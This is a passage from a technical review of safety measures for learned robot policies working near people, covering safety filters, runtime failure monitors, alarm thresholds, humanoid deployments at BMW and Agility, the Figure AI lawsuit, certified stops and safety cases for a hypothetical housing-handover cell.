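A filter's guarantee covers only the people, speeds and shapes in its model. The assumptions behind these tests differ considerably.

| Safeguard | Where the person is | How fast the person moves | What touches the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARA shield | Tracked with known maximum error and delay | At most 1.6 m/s for any body part | Energy limit for the shape of each robot part |
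| Parma and colleagues | 18 body points from a stereo camera, with a radar check | Measured speed, constant acceleration | No contact intended |
| Nurbayeva and Rubagotti | 14 spheres, known to within 1 mm | At most 2 m/s | No contact intended |
| Son and colleagues | Within range of the sensors on the arm | No stated maximum | No contact intended |

Assuming a human speed of 2 m/s rather than 1.6 m/s adds 16 cm to the distance the housing robot must keep, if the robot needs 0.4 seconds to react and stop. SARA shield also assumes that the person does not actively move into a painful contact. A person can still be hurt by hitting a stopped robot. In the collision model behind the ISO limits, a free hand that hits the motionless housing arm at 1.6 m/s experiences a force of about 330 N, above the 280 N limit for brief contact.

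The load changes both the mass and the surface that can hit a person. In tests by Römer and colleagues, the energy limit was 0.265 joules for a free hand, 0.014 joules for a trapped hand and 0.001 joules for a fork near an eye. If the same hand limits applied to the robot carrying the housing, with an effective mass of 12 kg, it could move at 0.21 m/s towards a free hand and 0.05 m/s towards a trapped one. The lower speed is a third of the 0.15 m/s that the ISO calculation allows for sustained clamping. The limits depend on the shape of the gripper, so they don't transfer directly, but the difference suggests how much a narrow or edged part could slow the robot. The integrator would also have to add the housing to the filter's model of the arm. Otherwise the filter would keep the gripper clear of the hand, but not the metal housing that sticks out in front of the gripper.

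Locating the person reliably may be the hardest requirement, since the filter cannot correct for a hand that its sensors miss. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this requirement with two identical low-cost computers that detect people independently and check each other for faults. The design targets performance level d. If one computer fails, the other can still stop the robot, but if both have the same weakness in detection, they would miss the same hand.

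Their stopping rule also shows how a plausible formula can set too short a distance. A language model helped derive it from ISO 13849-1 during design, and engineers were meant to verify the result. The robot stops if the distance is less than the maximum relative speed times the signal delay, plus 1.5 times the robot's braking distance. With the housing robot's figures, that is 2.6 × 0.1 + 1.5 × 0.15 = 0.49 m. The separation formula gives 0.89 m even without its margins for sensor error. The difference arises mainly because the stopping rule barely accounts for the 48 cm the person walks during the 0.3 seconds of braking.

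### How runtime monitors score unfamiliarity

A filter needs an explicit constraint, but a runtime monitor can check for problems that nobody has specified, such as a housing that has slipped in the gripper. Developers rarely have enough recorded failures to train a detector on, so most monitors are trained on successful runs and measure how far a new run departs from them.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor called FIPER that combines two scores. The first uses a pair of neural networks. One has random, fixed weights, and the developers train the other to reproduce its outputs on images from successful runs. The two networks' outputs match on familiar images and tend to differ on new ones, so the size of the difference measures unfamiliarity.

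The second score measures the policy's uncertainty about which actions to take. The software samples many possible action sequences from the policy for the same image and calculates their entropy, which is high when the proposals scatter and low when they form a few tight groups. Variance would be misleading. Suppose the housing policy proposes passing the worker's forearm at exactly 10 cm on the left or 10 cm on the right, equally often. The variance is 100 cm², yet both paths are sound. If the proposals are instead spread evenly between those two offsets, the variance falls to 33 cm², although many of the paths hit the arm. The entropy, calculated by sorting the offsets into ten 2 cm bins, correctly rises from ln 2 = 0.69 to ln 10 = 2.30.

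FIPER adds up each score over a short window and raises an alarm only when both totals are high. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) compares images with stored demonstrations, then uses a vision-language model to dismiss harmless differences, such as a changed background. This could remove many needless alarms, but it could also remove real ones, since such models recognised collisions poorly in the tests by Wang, Xu and Huang.

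### Setting the alarm threshold

Engineers usually choose a threshold by conformal prediction. They record M successful runs and note the highest score in each. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all M + 1 scores, so the chance that it exceeds all the earlier ones is at most 1/(M + 1). Setting the threshold at the highest recorded score limits the false alarm rate to 1/(M + 1), and setting it at the kth highest limits the rate to k/(M + 1).

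This result needs no assumption about the shape of the data's distribution, which makes it attractive for robots. But with ten calibration runs, the lowest false-alarm rate it can guarantee is 1/11, or about 9%. For the housing robot, that would allow up to 175 needless stops a day. Guaranteeing an average of no more than one a day would take about 1,919 successful cycles, a full day of production.

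The guarantee also has two gaps. First, it holds only if the calibration runs and the later runs come from the same distribution, as the proof in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) requires. A new lamp above the bench could break that condition. Second, it covers only false alarms. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) also calibrates its threshold on successful runs, which contain no information about how many failures the monitor will miss. If the arm lightly bumped the worker's hand in several calibration runs and everyone counted those runs as successes, the monitor would treat bumps as normal.

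### False alarms, misses and delay

Römer, Kobras and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a rope and pushing a chair. They calibrated it with 50 successful runs per simulated task and ten per real one, then changed object sizes and starting positions to provoke failures. The table gives averages over all five tasks. Delay is the share of the maximum task time that passed before the alarm, measured only for failures the monitor caught.

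| When the alarm sounds | Type of threshold | Failures caught | Successes without an alarm | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores high | Changes during the task | 91% | 65% | 30% |
| Both scores high | Changes during the task, with a formal bound | 72% | 84% | 47% |
| Both scores high | Constant, with a formal bound | 59% | 87% | 45% |
| Either score high | Constant | 93% | 43% | 20% |
| Either score high | Changes during the task | 100% | 5% | 2% |

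The researchers prefer the first version. If the housing policy failed in 1% of cycles, or 19 times a day, this version would catch about 17 of the failures and miss two. It would also stop about 665 good cycles a day, so 97% of its alarms would be false. Ordinary production probably resembles the calibration runs more closely than these tests did, which should reduce the number of false alarms. The version with the fewest false alarms would still stop about 250 good cycles a day at its measured rate, and it would miss eight of the 19 failures.

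The two versions of the monitor with a formal bound on false alarms exceeded it on average, raising them in 13–16% of successful runs across settings that allowed 1–10%. Many of the test runs took place under changed conditions, which the bound does not cover. The team also trained and calibrated the monitor on the same runs, whereas the proof requires separate ones. Performance also varied by task. The average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes cleared was 96% for pushing the chair and 66% for sorting blocks, compared with 50% for guessing.

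A delay of 30% would be nine seconds in a 30-second housing cycle. That is soon enough to stop a task that is slowly going wrong, but far too late for a collision, in which the force on a hand peaks within a few hundredths of a second. The monitor also predicts only whether the robot will finish its task, so even a perfect monitor would raise no alarm if the robot hurt the worker but still completed the delivery.

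Monitors can still be useful near people. A factory could have the monitor slow the arm instead of stopping it, so that a false alarm causes only a short delay. If an alarm reduced the speed of the final approach from 1 m/s to 0.15 m/s, it would add about three seconds, and 665 false alarms a day would add about half an hour.

### The "execution guarantee" and other recovery controllers

Ahmed and colleagues use the barrier method from the start of this section as a recovery controller, which acts before the robot reaches a situation the policy can't handle. Their "execution guarantee" means that a policy will perform as well as it can. Their h measures the quality of the robot's view and does not include the distance to a person. It is the product of two scores, one for how central the goal is in the camera image and one for how closely the image resembles the demonstrations. A quadratic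 program then makes the smallest change to the policy's action that keeps the arm where both scores are good.

The researchers tested the controller on a Franka arm that sorted sweets, using two kinds of diffusion policy trained on 40 to 45 demonstrations. In normal and cluttered scenes, the controller raised the success rate from 50–70% to 82–87%. When they started the arm in unfamiliar places, disturbed it or added new objects, the rate rose from 42–58% to 79–84%. The consistency across conditions is encouraging, since most of the policies' failures apparently began when the camera lost a useful view.

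The paper's proof of its "guarantee" has two apparent errors. The paper prints the constraint as ∇h·u ≤ αh, which would forbid the arm to move inward from the boundary, but its argument requires the opposite sign. The product of the two scores is also never negative, although the definition requires negative values outside the safe region, so a working version needs a cut-off. These may be slips in the write-up, and the experimental gains don't depend on them, but an integrator could not cite the proof as it stands.

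More importantly for the worker, the guarantee covers task success but not human safety. If the best view of the housing were on the far side of the worker's forearm, the controller could steer the robot into the forearm. The controller should therefore act before the safety filter, so that the filter checks the corrected action.

*SafeMimic* (Bahety, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) uses a learned predictor for a similar purpose in household tasks. Networks trained on simulated accidents estimate whether an action will cause a collision, excessive force or a lost grip. The robot tries the action with the lowest estimated risk, and if none looks acceptable, it backs up and tries another route. Such a predictor can cover hazards that are hard to express in a formula, such as a slipping grip. But because it is also learned, its estimates can fail in the same unfamiliar situations as the policy's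 actions.

### Human takeover

Suppose a supervisor needs one second to notice a problem, decide what to do and reach the control. At 1 m/s, the housing arm travels 1 m in that time and another 15 cm while braking. If it turns towards the worker's hand from half a metre away, it reaches the hand before the supervisor has done anything. Even if the supervisor had a finger on the button and reacted in a quarter of a second, the arm would travel 40 cm before stopping. At 0.15 m/s, the arm travels only about 15 cm during the one-second reaction, so takeover becomes realistic once another safeguard has slowed the arm. Some errors happen too fast for takeover at any arm speed. For example, a housing released 1 m above the floor lands in 0.45 seconds.

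Human takeover works better when the robot has stalled. While Son and colleagues collected their recovery data, the automatic controller moved the arm away from obstacles, and the operator guided it back only if the policy couldn't resume the task by itself. They report that this let the operator concentrate on the work, made long sessions less tiring and produced more consistent avoidance than human reflexes would. The operator was helping to train the robot, so the study doesn't measure how quickly or reliably people step in during production.

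Alarms could direct a supervisor's attention, but 665 false alarms in a 16-hour day would mean one every 87 seconds on average, and a supervisor who had just dismissed thirty of them might well dismiss the next. Taking over by hand also brings a person within reach of a powered arm that has just behaved unexpectedly, as in many of the fatal accidents in Layne's census. If the operator can steer the arm remotely, or the safety functions hold it still until someone resets them, a stalled handover can result in a lost cycle without an injury.

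## What factories and robot makers report

Laboratory tests of filters and monitors usually involve one robot working for a few hours. Factory robots run for much longer, but their makers and owners decide what to publish, and that is mostly operating hours, orders and customers' names. Much of this material is about humanoids rather than arms like the housing robot, probably because humanoids attract more press and investors.

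### Where the robots work

Companies such as Universal Robots sell equipment for training robot arms by demonstration, but sales don't show how many customers have put a trained policy into production or whether anyone works within the arm's reach.

In June 2026, BMW began using Figure 03, a humanoid robot made by the American company Figure AI, at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. *BMW's New Robot Is Sorting Car Parts in South Carolina* (Boeriu, 2026) describes the job as parts sequencing, which means putting components in the order the assembly line needs them. *На заводе BMW трудоустроили человекоподобных роботов* (Сергеев, 2026), a Russian news report based on an article at the car site Carscoops, adds that the robot places the parts in carts, which automated vehicles then take to the line. This means nobody has to stand next to the robot to receive a part, though people may still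 be able to walk up to it.

Boeriu calls this a deployment, but eWeek's *BMW’s Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI* (2026) describes BMW as expanding its tests at Spartanburg and Leipzig, Germany. In August, a photo caption in The Star's *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories* (2026) still referred to field tests at Spartanburg. The difference matters for safety because engineers often supervise a field test closely and can step in before a fault becomes an accident.

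Agility Robotics, based in Salem, Oregon, makes a humanoid robot called Digit. By September 2026, Digit was working at nine customer sites and had logged more than 65,000 hours, according to *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted in Claims Journal. The customers include the parts maker Schaeffler, the logistics company GXO and Toyota's Canadian manufacturing arm. Verdict gives the same number of hours, but both figures presumably came from Agility, so Verdict's report isn't independent confirmation. At a Schaeffler factory, Digit carries 11 kg baskets from a stamping press to a conveyor belt, and each trip takes about a minute.

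### 65,000 hours behind barriers

Agility Robotics states in *Built for the Real World* that every Digit robot in the field works behind physical barriers. The robots' logged hours therefore provide almost no evidence about close collaboration.

The housing cell would need about 16 years to run for 65,000 hours. If Digit had caused no harm in that time, the rule of three would exclude a rate above one harmful event in about 22,000 hours. However, the published total doesn't include a count of injuries, falls or emergency stops, and barriers kept people away for nearly all of those hours. If somebody was within reach of a powered Digit for one hour in every 1,000, for instance to clear a jam, the record would contain 65 hours of close work, which the housing cell completes in four days. Even with no injuries, 65 hours would exclude only rates above one in about 22 hours. Carrying baskets behind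 plexiglass also involves no handovers, so the record has no information about trapped fingers or parts released too early.

The hours do show that customers will use a humanoid for repetitive carrying and that it can do this work behind a barrier. Agility wants to remove the barrier mainly because of the space it takes up. Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, told Bloomberg that a warehouse can't hold 150 robots if each needs a 10-by-20 enclosure. Assuming those figures are in feet, the enclosures would cover about 2,800 m². Agility also has a strong financial reason to expand. In 2025 it had an operating loss of $140 million on revenue of about $1.8 million, and by September 2026 it had about $300 million in multiyear orders.

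*Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes the company's plans for fleets that work without cages. If 500 robots each ran for 16 hours a day, they would match Digit's present record of 65,000 hours in about eight days. At the same rate, a fault that has occurred once in Digit's history would recur about every eight days, possibly with somebody nearby.

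### How much of Digit's control is learned

Part of Digit's control is learned, but not necessarily from demonstrations. NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* describes a model that Agility developed with Nvidia's simulation tools, Isaac Sim and Isaac Lab, to coordinate the robot's whole body. A simulated robot can learn to balance by trial and error, without demonstrations, because its falls do no damage.

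Agility has revealed little about the models and data behind Digit's individual tasks, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 65,000 hours, if any, involved a policy trained to imitate people. On a fixed route between a press and a conveyor belt, a conventional program could set the destination while a learned controller moves the legs.

Figure AI's robots are probably closer to the housing robot in this respect. Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* reports that the company has its own vision-language-action model, Helix, and developers usually train such models on demonstrations. But a factory needs to know which version of the model controls which task before it can apply one robot's record to another.

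### Why cutting the power can be dangerous

A category 0 stop, which cuts a machine's power immediately, makes a two-legged robot fall because the robot stays upright only by constantly correcting its balance.

The energy in such a fall is large compared with the limits for contact. The previous generation of Digit weighs about 65 kg. If its centre of mass dropped by half a metre, the fall would release about 320 joules. In the collision model behind the ISO limits, a hand absorbs about 0.5 joules when the force reaches 280 N. A person under the robot wouldn't absorb all 320 joules, but even 1% would be about six times the hand limit.

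Agility encountered the problem while improving Digit's emergency stop. The third generation of Digit had only a remote stop button. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but the robot fell if it lost contact with the controller. According to Heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, later versions have a dedicated onboard safety computer and a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot has halted without falling.

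This account is more credible than most company statements because it includes failures that Agility could have left out, although it also helps sell the next model. It omits how often Digit fell and how often the new stop has worked.

The integrator of the housing arm can use a learned policy without trusting it, because the brakes work whatever the policy does. This important argument for learned control is weaker for a legged robot that uses a category 1 stop, because some of its control software has to work correctly during the stop and for as long as the robot stands afterwards.

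### The feasibility study on certified stops

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, August 2026), by four engineers at Siemens, examines how much of a humanoid's stopping process can be certified with existing methods. The engineers built a small workcell for a Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid, which walked between two stations along a conveyor and moved a one-inch cube. The conveyor enclosed most of the 3 by 1.5 m area, and a light curtain guarded the open side. When something interrupted the curtain or somebody pressed the emergency stop, a safety controller wirelessly commanded the robot to stop and stand still. The robot could resume only after a manual reset.

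The study compares this cell with a Siemens example of an ordinary emergency stop. In that example, detecting the demand to stop contributes 0.9 dangerous failures per billion hours, processing it 5.0, and the two switches that cut the power 1.45. The total of about 7.35 is low enough for PL e. Cutting the humanoid's power would make it fall, so a wireless link and the robot's balance controller replace the switches. Nobody has established a failure rate for that combination, and without one engineers can't calculate a performance level for the whole stop.

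The robot also takes up most of the stopping time:

| Step | Time (ms) | Can existing methods assess it? |
|---|---|---|
| The light curtain detects an intrusion | 11 | Yes |
| The input module passes on the signal | 4–10 | Yes |
| The safety controller completes a cycle | 15–40 | Yes |
| The wireless command reaches the robot | 30–39, or up to 192 before a timeout | Yes |
| The robot's computer processes the command | 5–20 | No |
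| The robot reaches a balanced standstill | 300–1,000 | No |

Ding and colleagues give a worst-case total time of about 1.1 seconds. This appears to include the usual wireless delay of 39 milliseconds. Using the timeout instead would raise the total to about 1.27 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.8 m in the shorter time and 2 m in the longer one. Both distances exceed the cell's shorter side, even without an allowance for an arm reaching through the curtain. The robot might also be walking towards the person.

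If a legged robot receives a stop command while one foot is in the air, it has to put that foot down before it can stand still, and an abrupt halt could tip it over. The separation distance therefore has to allow for the point in the stride when stopping takes longest. The study mentions a learned monitor that predicts whether the robot can still stop safely and intervenes before a safe stop becomes impossible. Such a monitor could prevent falls, but its output is a probability and can't by itself supply the missing failure rate.

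The study reports one set of reliability trials, in which engineers cut off communication while the robot was moving. They switched off the wireless access point, disconnected an antenna, unplugged a network cable and stopped the safety controller, three times each. The robot stopped in all 12 trials, after 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. The slowest trial exceeded the stated worst case of 1.1 seconds, which suggests that the worst-case calculation should include the timeout.

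Twelve successes are encouraging after Agility's experience with lost communication, but the true fall rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. Ding and colleagues planned 20 to 30 trials for each of several other situations, including a person crossing the light curtain while the robot walks or picks up the cube, but left those reliability results and the full measurements of stopping distance to later work. Their robot also carried almost no weight, whereas Digit 5 is supposed to lift about 23 kg. A heavy load would change both a robot's balance and its stopping distance.

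The study's authors don't claim to have certified the robot. They work for the company that makes the cell's safety controller, so they have an interest in showing that this part of the system works. That interest makes their finding about the missing failure rate more convincing, because without the rate they can't present the complete system as certified.

### What Agility and Nvidia promise for Digit 5

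Agility unveiled Digit 5 in September 2026 and plans to ship it in 2027. The company intends it to work near people without a barrier, loading machines, sorting parts and inspecting items. According to Agility, cameras or other sensors and AI software will detect a person nearby, and the robot will stop or sit down if necessary to avoid a collision. Lights and sounds will warn people before it moves.

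Sitting is a sensible response for a robot that might fall, because it lowers the centre of mass. But sitting down takes time, and the robot needs enough room to do it. If Digit 5 walked at 1 m/s and took one second to stop, like the G1 in the slowest case, the separation formula would give

S = 1.6 × 1.1 + 1 × 0.1 + ½ × 1 × 1 + 0.2 = 2.56 m

This calculation uses the housing arm's reaction time and margins, and Digit 5 may stop faster. At that distance, the robot would stop whenever someone approached it in an ordinary aisle. The operator of a busy warehouse would have to choose between frequent interruptions and routes that keep people away from the robot.

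Agility calls its goal "cooperative safety", which it defines as working in the same space as people at a safe distance. In the taxonomy that Heinold and colleagues use, this is mostly coexistence. The housing robot's job requires coming close enough to put a housing into a worker's hand. To do that, Digit 5 would also need limits on contact force, a way to release the part safely and evidence that it stays upright if the worker pulls on the part.

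Digit 5 will detect people using IGX Thor, an Nvidia computer. IGX Thor is part of Halos for Robotics, which Agility describes as the first complete safety platform for robot computing. *Nvidia targets robot safety as humanoids edge toward factory floors* (Wang, 2026) reported on Nvidia's move into robot safety in June. Ding and colleagues' robot had no safety-rated computer, so suitable hardware could fill one of the gaps they found. But having that hardware wouldn't show that the detection software recognises a worker crouching behind a cart, or that the robot can stop in mid-step.

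Agility accepts that AI used for safety needs measured performance, including known causes of failure, and monitoring after installation to catch any gradual decline in performance. These commitments are useful, but customers also need the measurements. The company plans to expand in Europe from early 2027. There, a learned system that stops Digit 5 could need assessment by a notified body under the Machinery Regulation.

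Agility is also working with FORT Robotics on safety systems outside the robot. One is a pendant that lets a supervisor stop a robot immediately. Another would add external sensing, which could detect someone coming around a corner before Digit's own sensors could. The pendant is more useful once a robot has begun to behave oddly. If the supervisor took one second to react and a robot moving at 1 m/s took another second to stop, the robot would travel about 1.5 m in that time.

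### The Figure AI lawsuit

Robert Gruendel, Figure AI's former head of product safety, sued the company in federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He claims that Figure AI dismissed safety concerns and fired him days after he raised some of them with executives, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). *Engineer says he was fired after warning* (Ngo, 2025) reported that one of his warnings was that the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull.

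According to Kalil's account of the complaint, Gruendel alleges that Figure 02, the predecessor of the model now at BMW, produced forces more than 20 times the human pain threshold in impact tests. A malfunctioning robot also allegedly punched a steel refrigerator, leaving a gash about 6 mm deep and narrowly missing an employee. Gruendel further alleges that the company removed or downgraded safety features and let employees stand near robots without the required barriers, training or reliable emergency stops. Robotics & Automation News (2025) also reports the allegation that executives "gutted" a safety plan that Gruendel had prepared before a funding round.

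Figure AI denies wrongdoing. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company had fired Gruendel for poor performance and would discredit the "falsehoods" in court. According to Kalil's account of the complaint, Gruendel had received a raise and a positive review a few weeks before he was fired. No ruling seems to have become public by early December 2026, so the claims remain unproven.

The force figure is hard to interpret without the body part and the shape of the surface. Twenty times the pain threshold would be 1,600 N using the Fraunhofer threshold of 80 N for a blow to the temple, or 2,600 N using the ISO limit of 130 N. Either force would be very dangerous to a person's head, but a powerful robot can be acceptable behind a barrier. The allegations about missing barriers and unreliable stops therefore matter more than the force alone, because they concern whether anyone was exposed to it.

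The reported claims mainly concern tests, the company's own staff and its plans for home robots. They don't establish that workers at BMW were in danger, although the plant used Figure 02 before Figure 03 arrived.

The lawsuit also shows how easily a near miss can stay hidden. A damaged refrigerator doesn't count as a severe injury under US reporting rules, and this alleged incident became public because a former employee sued. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists the case in its monitor of AI incidents. *Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks* (2025), the OECD entry, repeats the allegations in an AI-generated summary, so it isn't a separate finding. Agility refers to public demonstrations in which other makers' robots bump into or strike people. As a competitor, it has an interest in saying so, but such contacts would rarely reach accident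 statistics. The shortage of official findings about humanoids is therefore weak evidence that they are safe.

### How soon people and humanoids could work together

The most confident claim comes from a robot maker, apparently Agility's chief executive, who says in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* that cooperative safety is a hard problem the company has solved. Agility's own safety article describes working beyond barriers as an aim. This more cautious version fits the evidence better, because Digit 5 is due to ship in 2027 and has no record of ordinary production among people. Agility also can't yet point to a dedicated standard that Digit 5 meets, because ISO 25785-1, the standard for balancing robots that the company is helping to write, is unfinished.

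Other makers expect to take longer. Generative Bionics, an Italian company, plans to begin testing its humanoid in a working shipyard in early 2027 and to launch it commercially between 2028 and 2030. In Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026), its chief executive, Daniele Pucci, distinguishes a machine that is clever on average from one that is safe in the worst case. For worst-case safety, the company relies on a skin that senses force and proximity over the robot's body, and on independent safety controls. It sells that approach, so it also has a commercial interest in its warnings, but touch sensing would address a weakness of policies that rely on cameras. The same article cites a forecast that manufacturers will ship more than 50,000 humanoids in 2026, so companies could be selling them faster than evidence on their safety accumulates.

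Experts cited in a New York Times article republished by The Star warn that humanoids may not make car factories as efficient as their supporters claim. Bloomberg's report on Digit 5 describes legged humanoids as less predictable and riskier near people than similar machines on wheels. Legs may be worth the risk where a robot has to climb stairs or step over obstacles. At the housing station, a fixed arm is the better choice because legs would not help the robot hand over a part and it could fall.

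A customer who wants to remove a barrier could ask the maker how many hours the robot has run with someone within reach, and for a record of every fall, protective stop and unplanned contact in that time. The maker would also need to state the software version and the load, because 1,000 hours with an empty gripper are little evidence of how safely a new policy carries 23 kg past someone's knees.

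## Building a safety case for one workplace

The integrator of the housing cell has accident statistics, force measurements, failure rates for safety functions and trials of similar policies, but none of these settles whether the worker may stand beside the arm. A safety case sets out the reasons for that decision. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) use a common definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

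One claim in the case might be that the arm never presses on a worker's hand with more than 140 N for longer than half a second. The argument is that the force depends on the arm's speed and effective mass, that a certified function limits the arm to 0.15 m/s near people, and that the arm backs away when it detects contact. The evidence would be the function's certificate, force measurements at places where a hand could be trapped, and tests of the retreat. Separating claim, argument and evidence makes weak points easier to find. For example, if the engineers measured the forces with an empty gripper, the evidence does not support the claim, because the housing that the gripper carries adds 2 kg.

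### Assurance methods for learned components

*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) explains why a safety argument may suit learned software better than fixed rules. Functional-safety standards tie the measures against software faults to an integrity level, and the standards for the EU's Machinery Directive made no provision for machine learning in safety functions. The paper proposes arguing, for each machine, that the chosen measures are sufficient. This gives the integrator more freedom, but the result depends on how well the argument is reviewed.

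AMLAS, the method that Hawkins and colleagues developed at the University of York, has six stages. Engineers decide which safety requirements apply to the learned component, turn them into measurable requirements for the model, specify and collect the data, train the model, verify it, and test it again once it is part of the machine. The model's requirements may be less strict where a conventional component provides backup. This is the most useful rule in the method for the housing cell, because the policy has one less requirement to meet for every hazard that a certified stop covers.

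AMLAS requires the data to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For the housing policy, relevant data would be recorded with the cameras where they will be in production. A set with 490 right-handed receivers and ten left-handed ones would be unbalanced. AMLAS also requires verification data that the developers never see, chosen to make the model fail.

Hawkins and colleagues wrote AMLAS mainly for models that classify things, such as pedestrian detectors, so it fits a robot policy imperfectly. A policy's outputs change its later inputs, so held-out recordings alone can't show how its errors build up, and verification has to include runs on the arm. Applying AMLAS also takes considerable effort. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies it to a single learned component in a car's emergency braking system, and the process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence.

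Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014) pointed out early on, in *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics*, that the forthcoming ISO/TS 15066 assumed experts could assess the finished task, software and workplace before anyone used the robot. A worker who teaches the robot a new task during a shift breaks that assumption. Eder and colleagues proposed building safety constraints into the learning algorithm and moving part of the assurance to runtime, where a monitor has to check only what the robot is about to do rather than everything it might ever do. They tested neither idea. SARA shield now does roughly what they wanted from the monitor by checking each movement before the robot makes it, but the ordinary behaviour-cloning loss still has no term for injury.

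### Finding the hazards

A safety case can cover only the hazards that someone has identified. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* breaks a job into steps and applies guide words to the critical ones to find hazards. If the step is opening the gripper, "early" suggests a dropped housing, "late" suggests a worker tugging at a part the robot still holds, and "other than" suggests a gripper that closes instead. The team then rates each scenario's severity and likelihood. Because there are few historical data, the likelihood is an expert's estimate rather than a measured rate.

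Simulation can test whether the list is complete. In *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces*, Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021) rewarded a simulated worker for getting into dangerous situations. The worker could combine walking and bending in 36 ways, so there were about 2.8 trillion possible sequences of eight actions, far too many to try. The researchers planted one flaw in each of six workplaces and ran ten searches per workplace. The search guided by the reward missed the flaw in one of the 60 runs, and a random search missed it in seven.

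The method counts a situation as unsafe only if the robot could hit someone too hard, so it would miss a dropped part or a sharp edge. It also assumes that the robot always reacts the same way to the same human actions, which is not true of a diffusion policy, so the engineers would have to replay each sequence many times.

### Hazards that a stop or a speed limit covers

The table lists seven hazards in the housing cell and whether the main safeguard against each depends on what the policy does.

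| Hazard | Main safeguard | Does it work whatever the policy does? |
|---|---|---|
| The arm strikes a free hand | Certified speed limit near people | Yes |
| The arm clamps a hand against the fixture | Speed limit, contact detection and a retreat | Yes, if the retreat is also outside the policy |
| A second person enters | Scanner that slows or stops the arm | Yes, where the scanner can see |
| The arm restarts unexpectedly | Protective stop with a manual reset | Yes, once a sensor has triggered the stop |
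| A sharp edge cuts the worker | Rounding the edge | Yes, but only if no edge remains |
| The housing drops | Grip that opens only when the worker holds the part | Partly |
| The gripper closes on a gloved hand | Limits on grip force and on where the gripper may close | Partly |

The integrator should assume that the arm will sometimes touch the worker. *R2HandoverSim* (Zhang, Dhafer and colleagues, 2026) compared four handover methods on a simulated UR5e arm, which touched a motionless hand in 3.6–10.2% of trials. The software checked for contact last and recorded only the first failure in each trial, so these figures exclude any contact in trials that had already failed another check. Among the trials that reached the contact check, the rate was between 5% and 16%. These were planning methods, and an imitation policy might do better or worse, but the result is a reason not to rely on the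 arm avoiding contact. At 0.15 m/s, the collision formula predicts a force of 31 N on a free hand, about a ninth of the limit for brief contact. The remaining gap is the worker's own movement, since a hand that swings into a stationary arm can still exceed the limit. The 0.15 m/s speed is also meant for contact with hands, so the handover point should be well below the worker's face.

If the hand is trapped against the fixture that holds the product, the formula predicts a force of about 142 N at the same speed. Measured forces on commercial cobots have exceeded such predictions, so the integrator has to measure the force in this cell. An ordinary stop is not enough, because the brakes may hold the arm in place with the hand still under it. The arm needs a tested way to back away, or the worker needs a way to push it off. A better remedy is a fixture with enough room for a hand at every position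 the workspace limit allows. The gap in the safety case is the choice of test points. The integrator has to test the worst points the arm can reach, which may be nowhere near the demonstrated path.

If a second person approaches, a certified scanner can still slow the arm, because it responds to anyone within the separation distance and does not need to count people. A camera-based hand detector would be a poor substitute. In *Testing Human-Hand Segmentation*, Jalayer, Chen and colleagues (2025) photographed people working with a FANUC arm and scored how well the detected hand area overlapped the real one, where 1 is perfect. Their best detector's score fell from 0.47 with one gloved operator to 0.35 with two, a situation missing from its training images. However, the scanner can miss a colleague who leans over a cabinet or reaches in above its beam.

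**Unexpected restart.** A restart interlock with a sensor at the bin stops the arm when a worker reaches in for a snagged housing. At PL d, the equipment should very rarely fail dangerously, so the interlock is more likely to fail because people bypass it. Sanders and colleagues examined 77 US robot accidents and found that the causes included guards and interlocks that workers could easily bypass. If parts snag ten times a day and workers have to walk to the reset button each time, somebody may eventually tape over the sensor. Reducing the number of snags therefore also gives workers less reason to bypass the interlock.

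### Hazards that depend on the scene

Suppose the housing has a sharp burr with a contact area of 0.1 cm². At 0.15 m/s, the pressure on a free hand would be about 310 N/cm², below the limit of 380 for brief contact. On a trapped hand it would be about 1,420 N/cm², more than seven times the limit for sustained contact. To meet that limit, the arm would have to slow to 0.02 m/s, and the last half metre would take 25 seconds of a 30-second cycle. These figures only illustrate the scale of the problem, since the standard does not permit sharp shapes. Rounding the edge removes the hazard, and inspection records are the evidence. A worn cutting tool may still leave an occasional burr, and the way the policy grips the part determines whether that burr is the first thing to touch the worker.

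A common rule is to open the gripper when the sensed load falls, but a hand that brushes the part from below also reduces the load, so the robot can drop the part. In *Active Contact Sensing for Robust Robot-to-Human Object Handover*, Li, Shao and Hsu (2026) made the robot test the worker's grip by moving the object slightly up and down. A firm grasp resists in both directions, while an accidental touch resists in only one. The gripper opens when a statistical model gives 99% confidence that the person can bear half the object's weight (about 10 N for the housing) and push back with 0.5 N in each direction.

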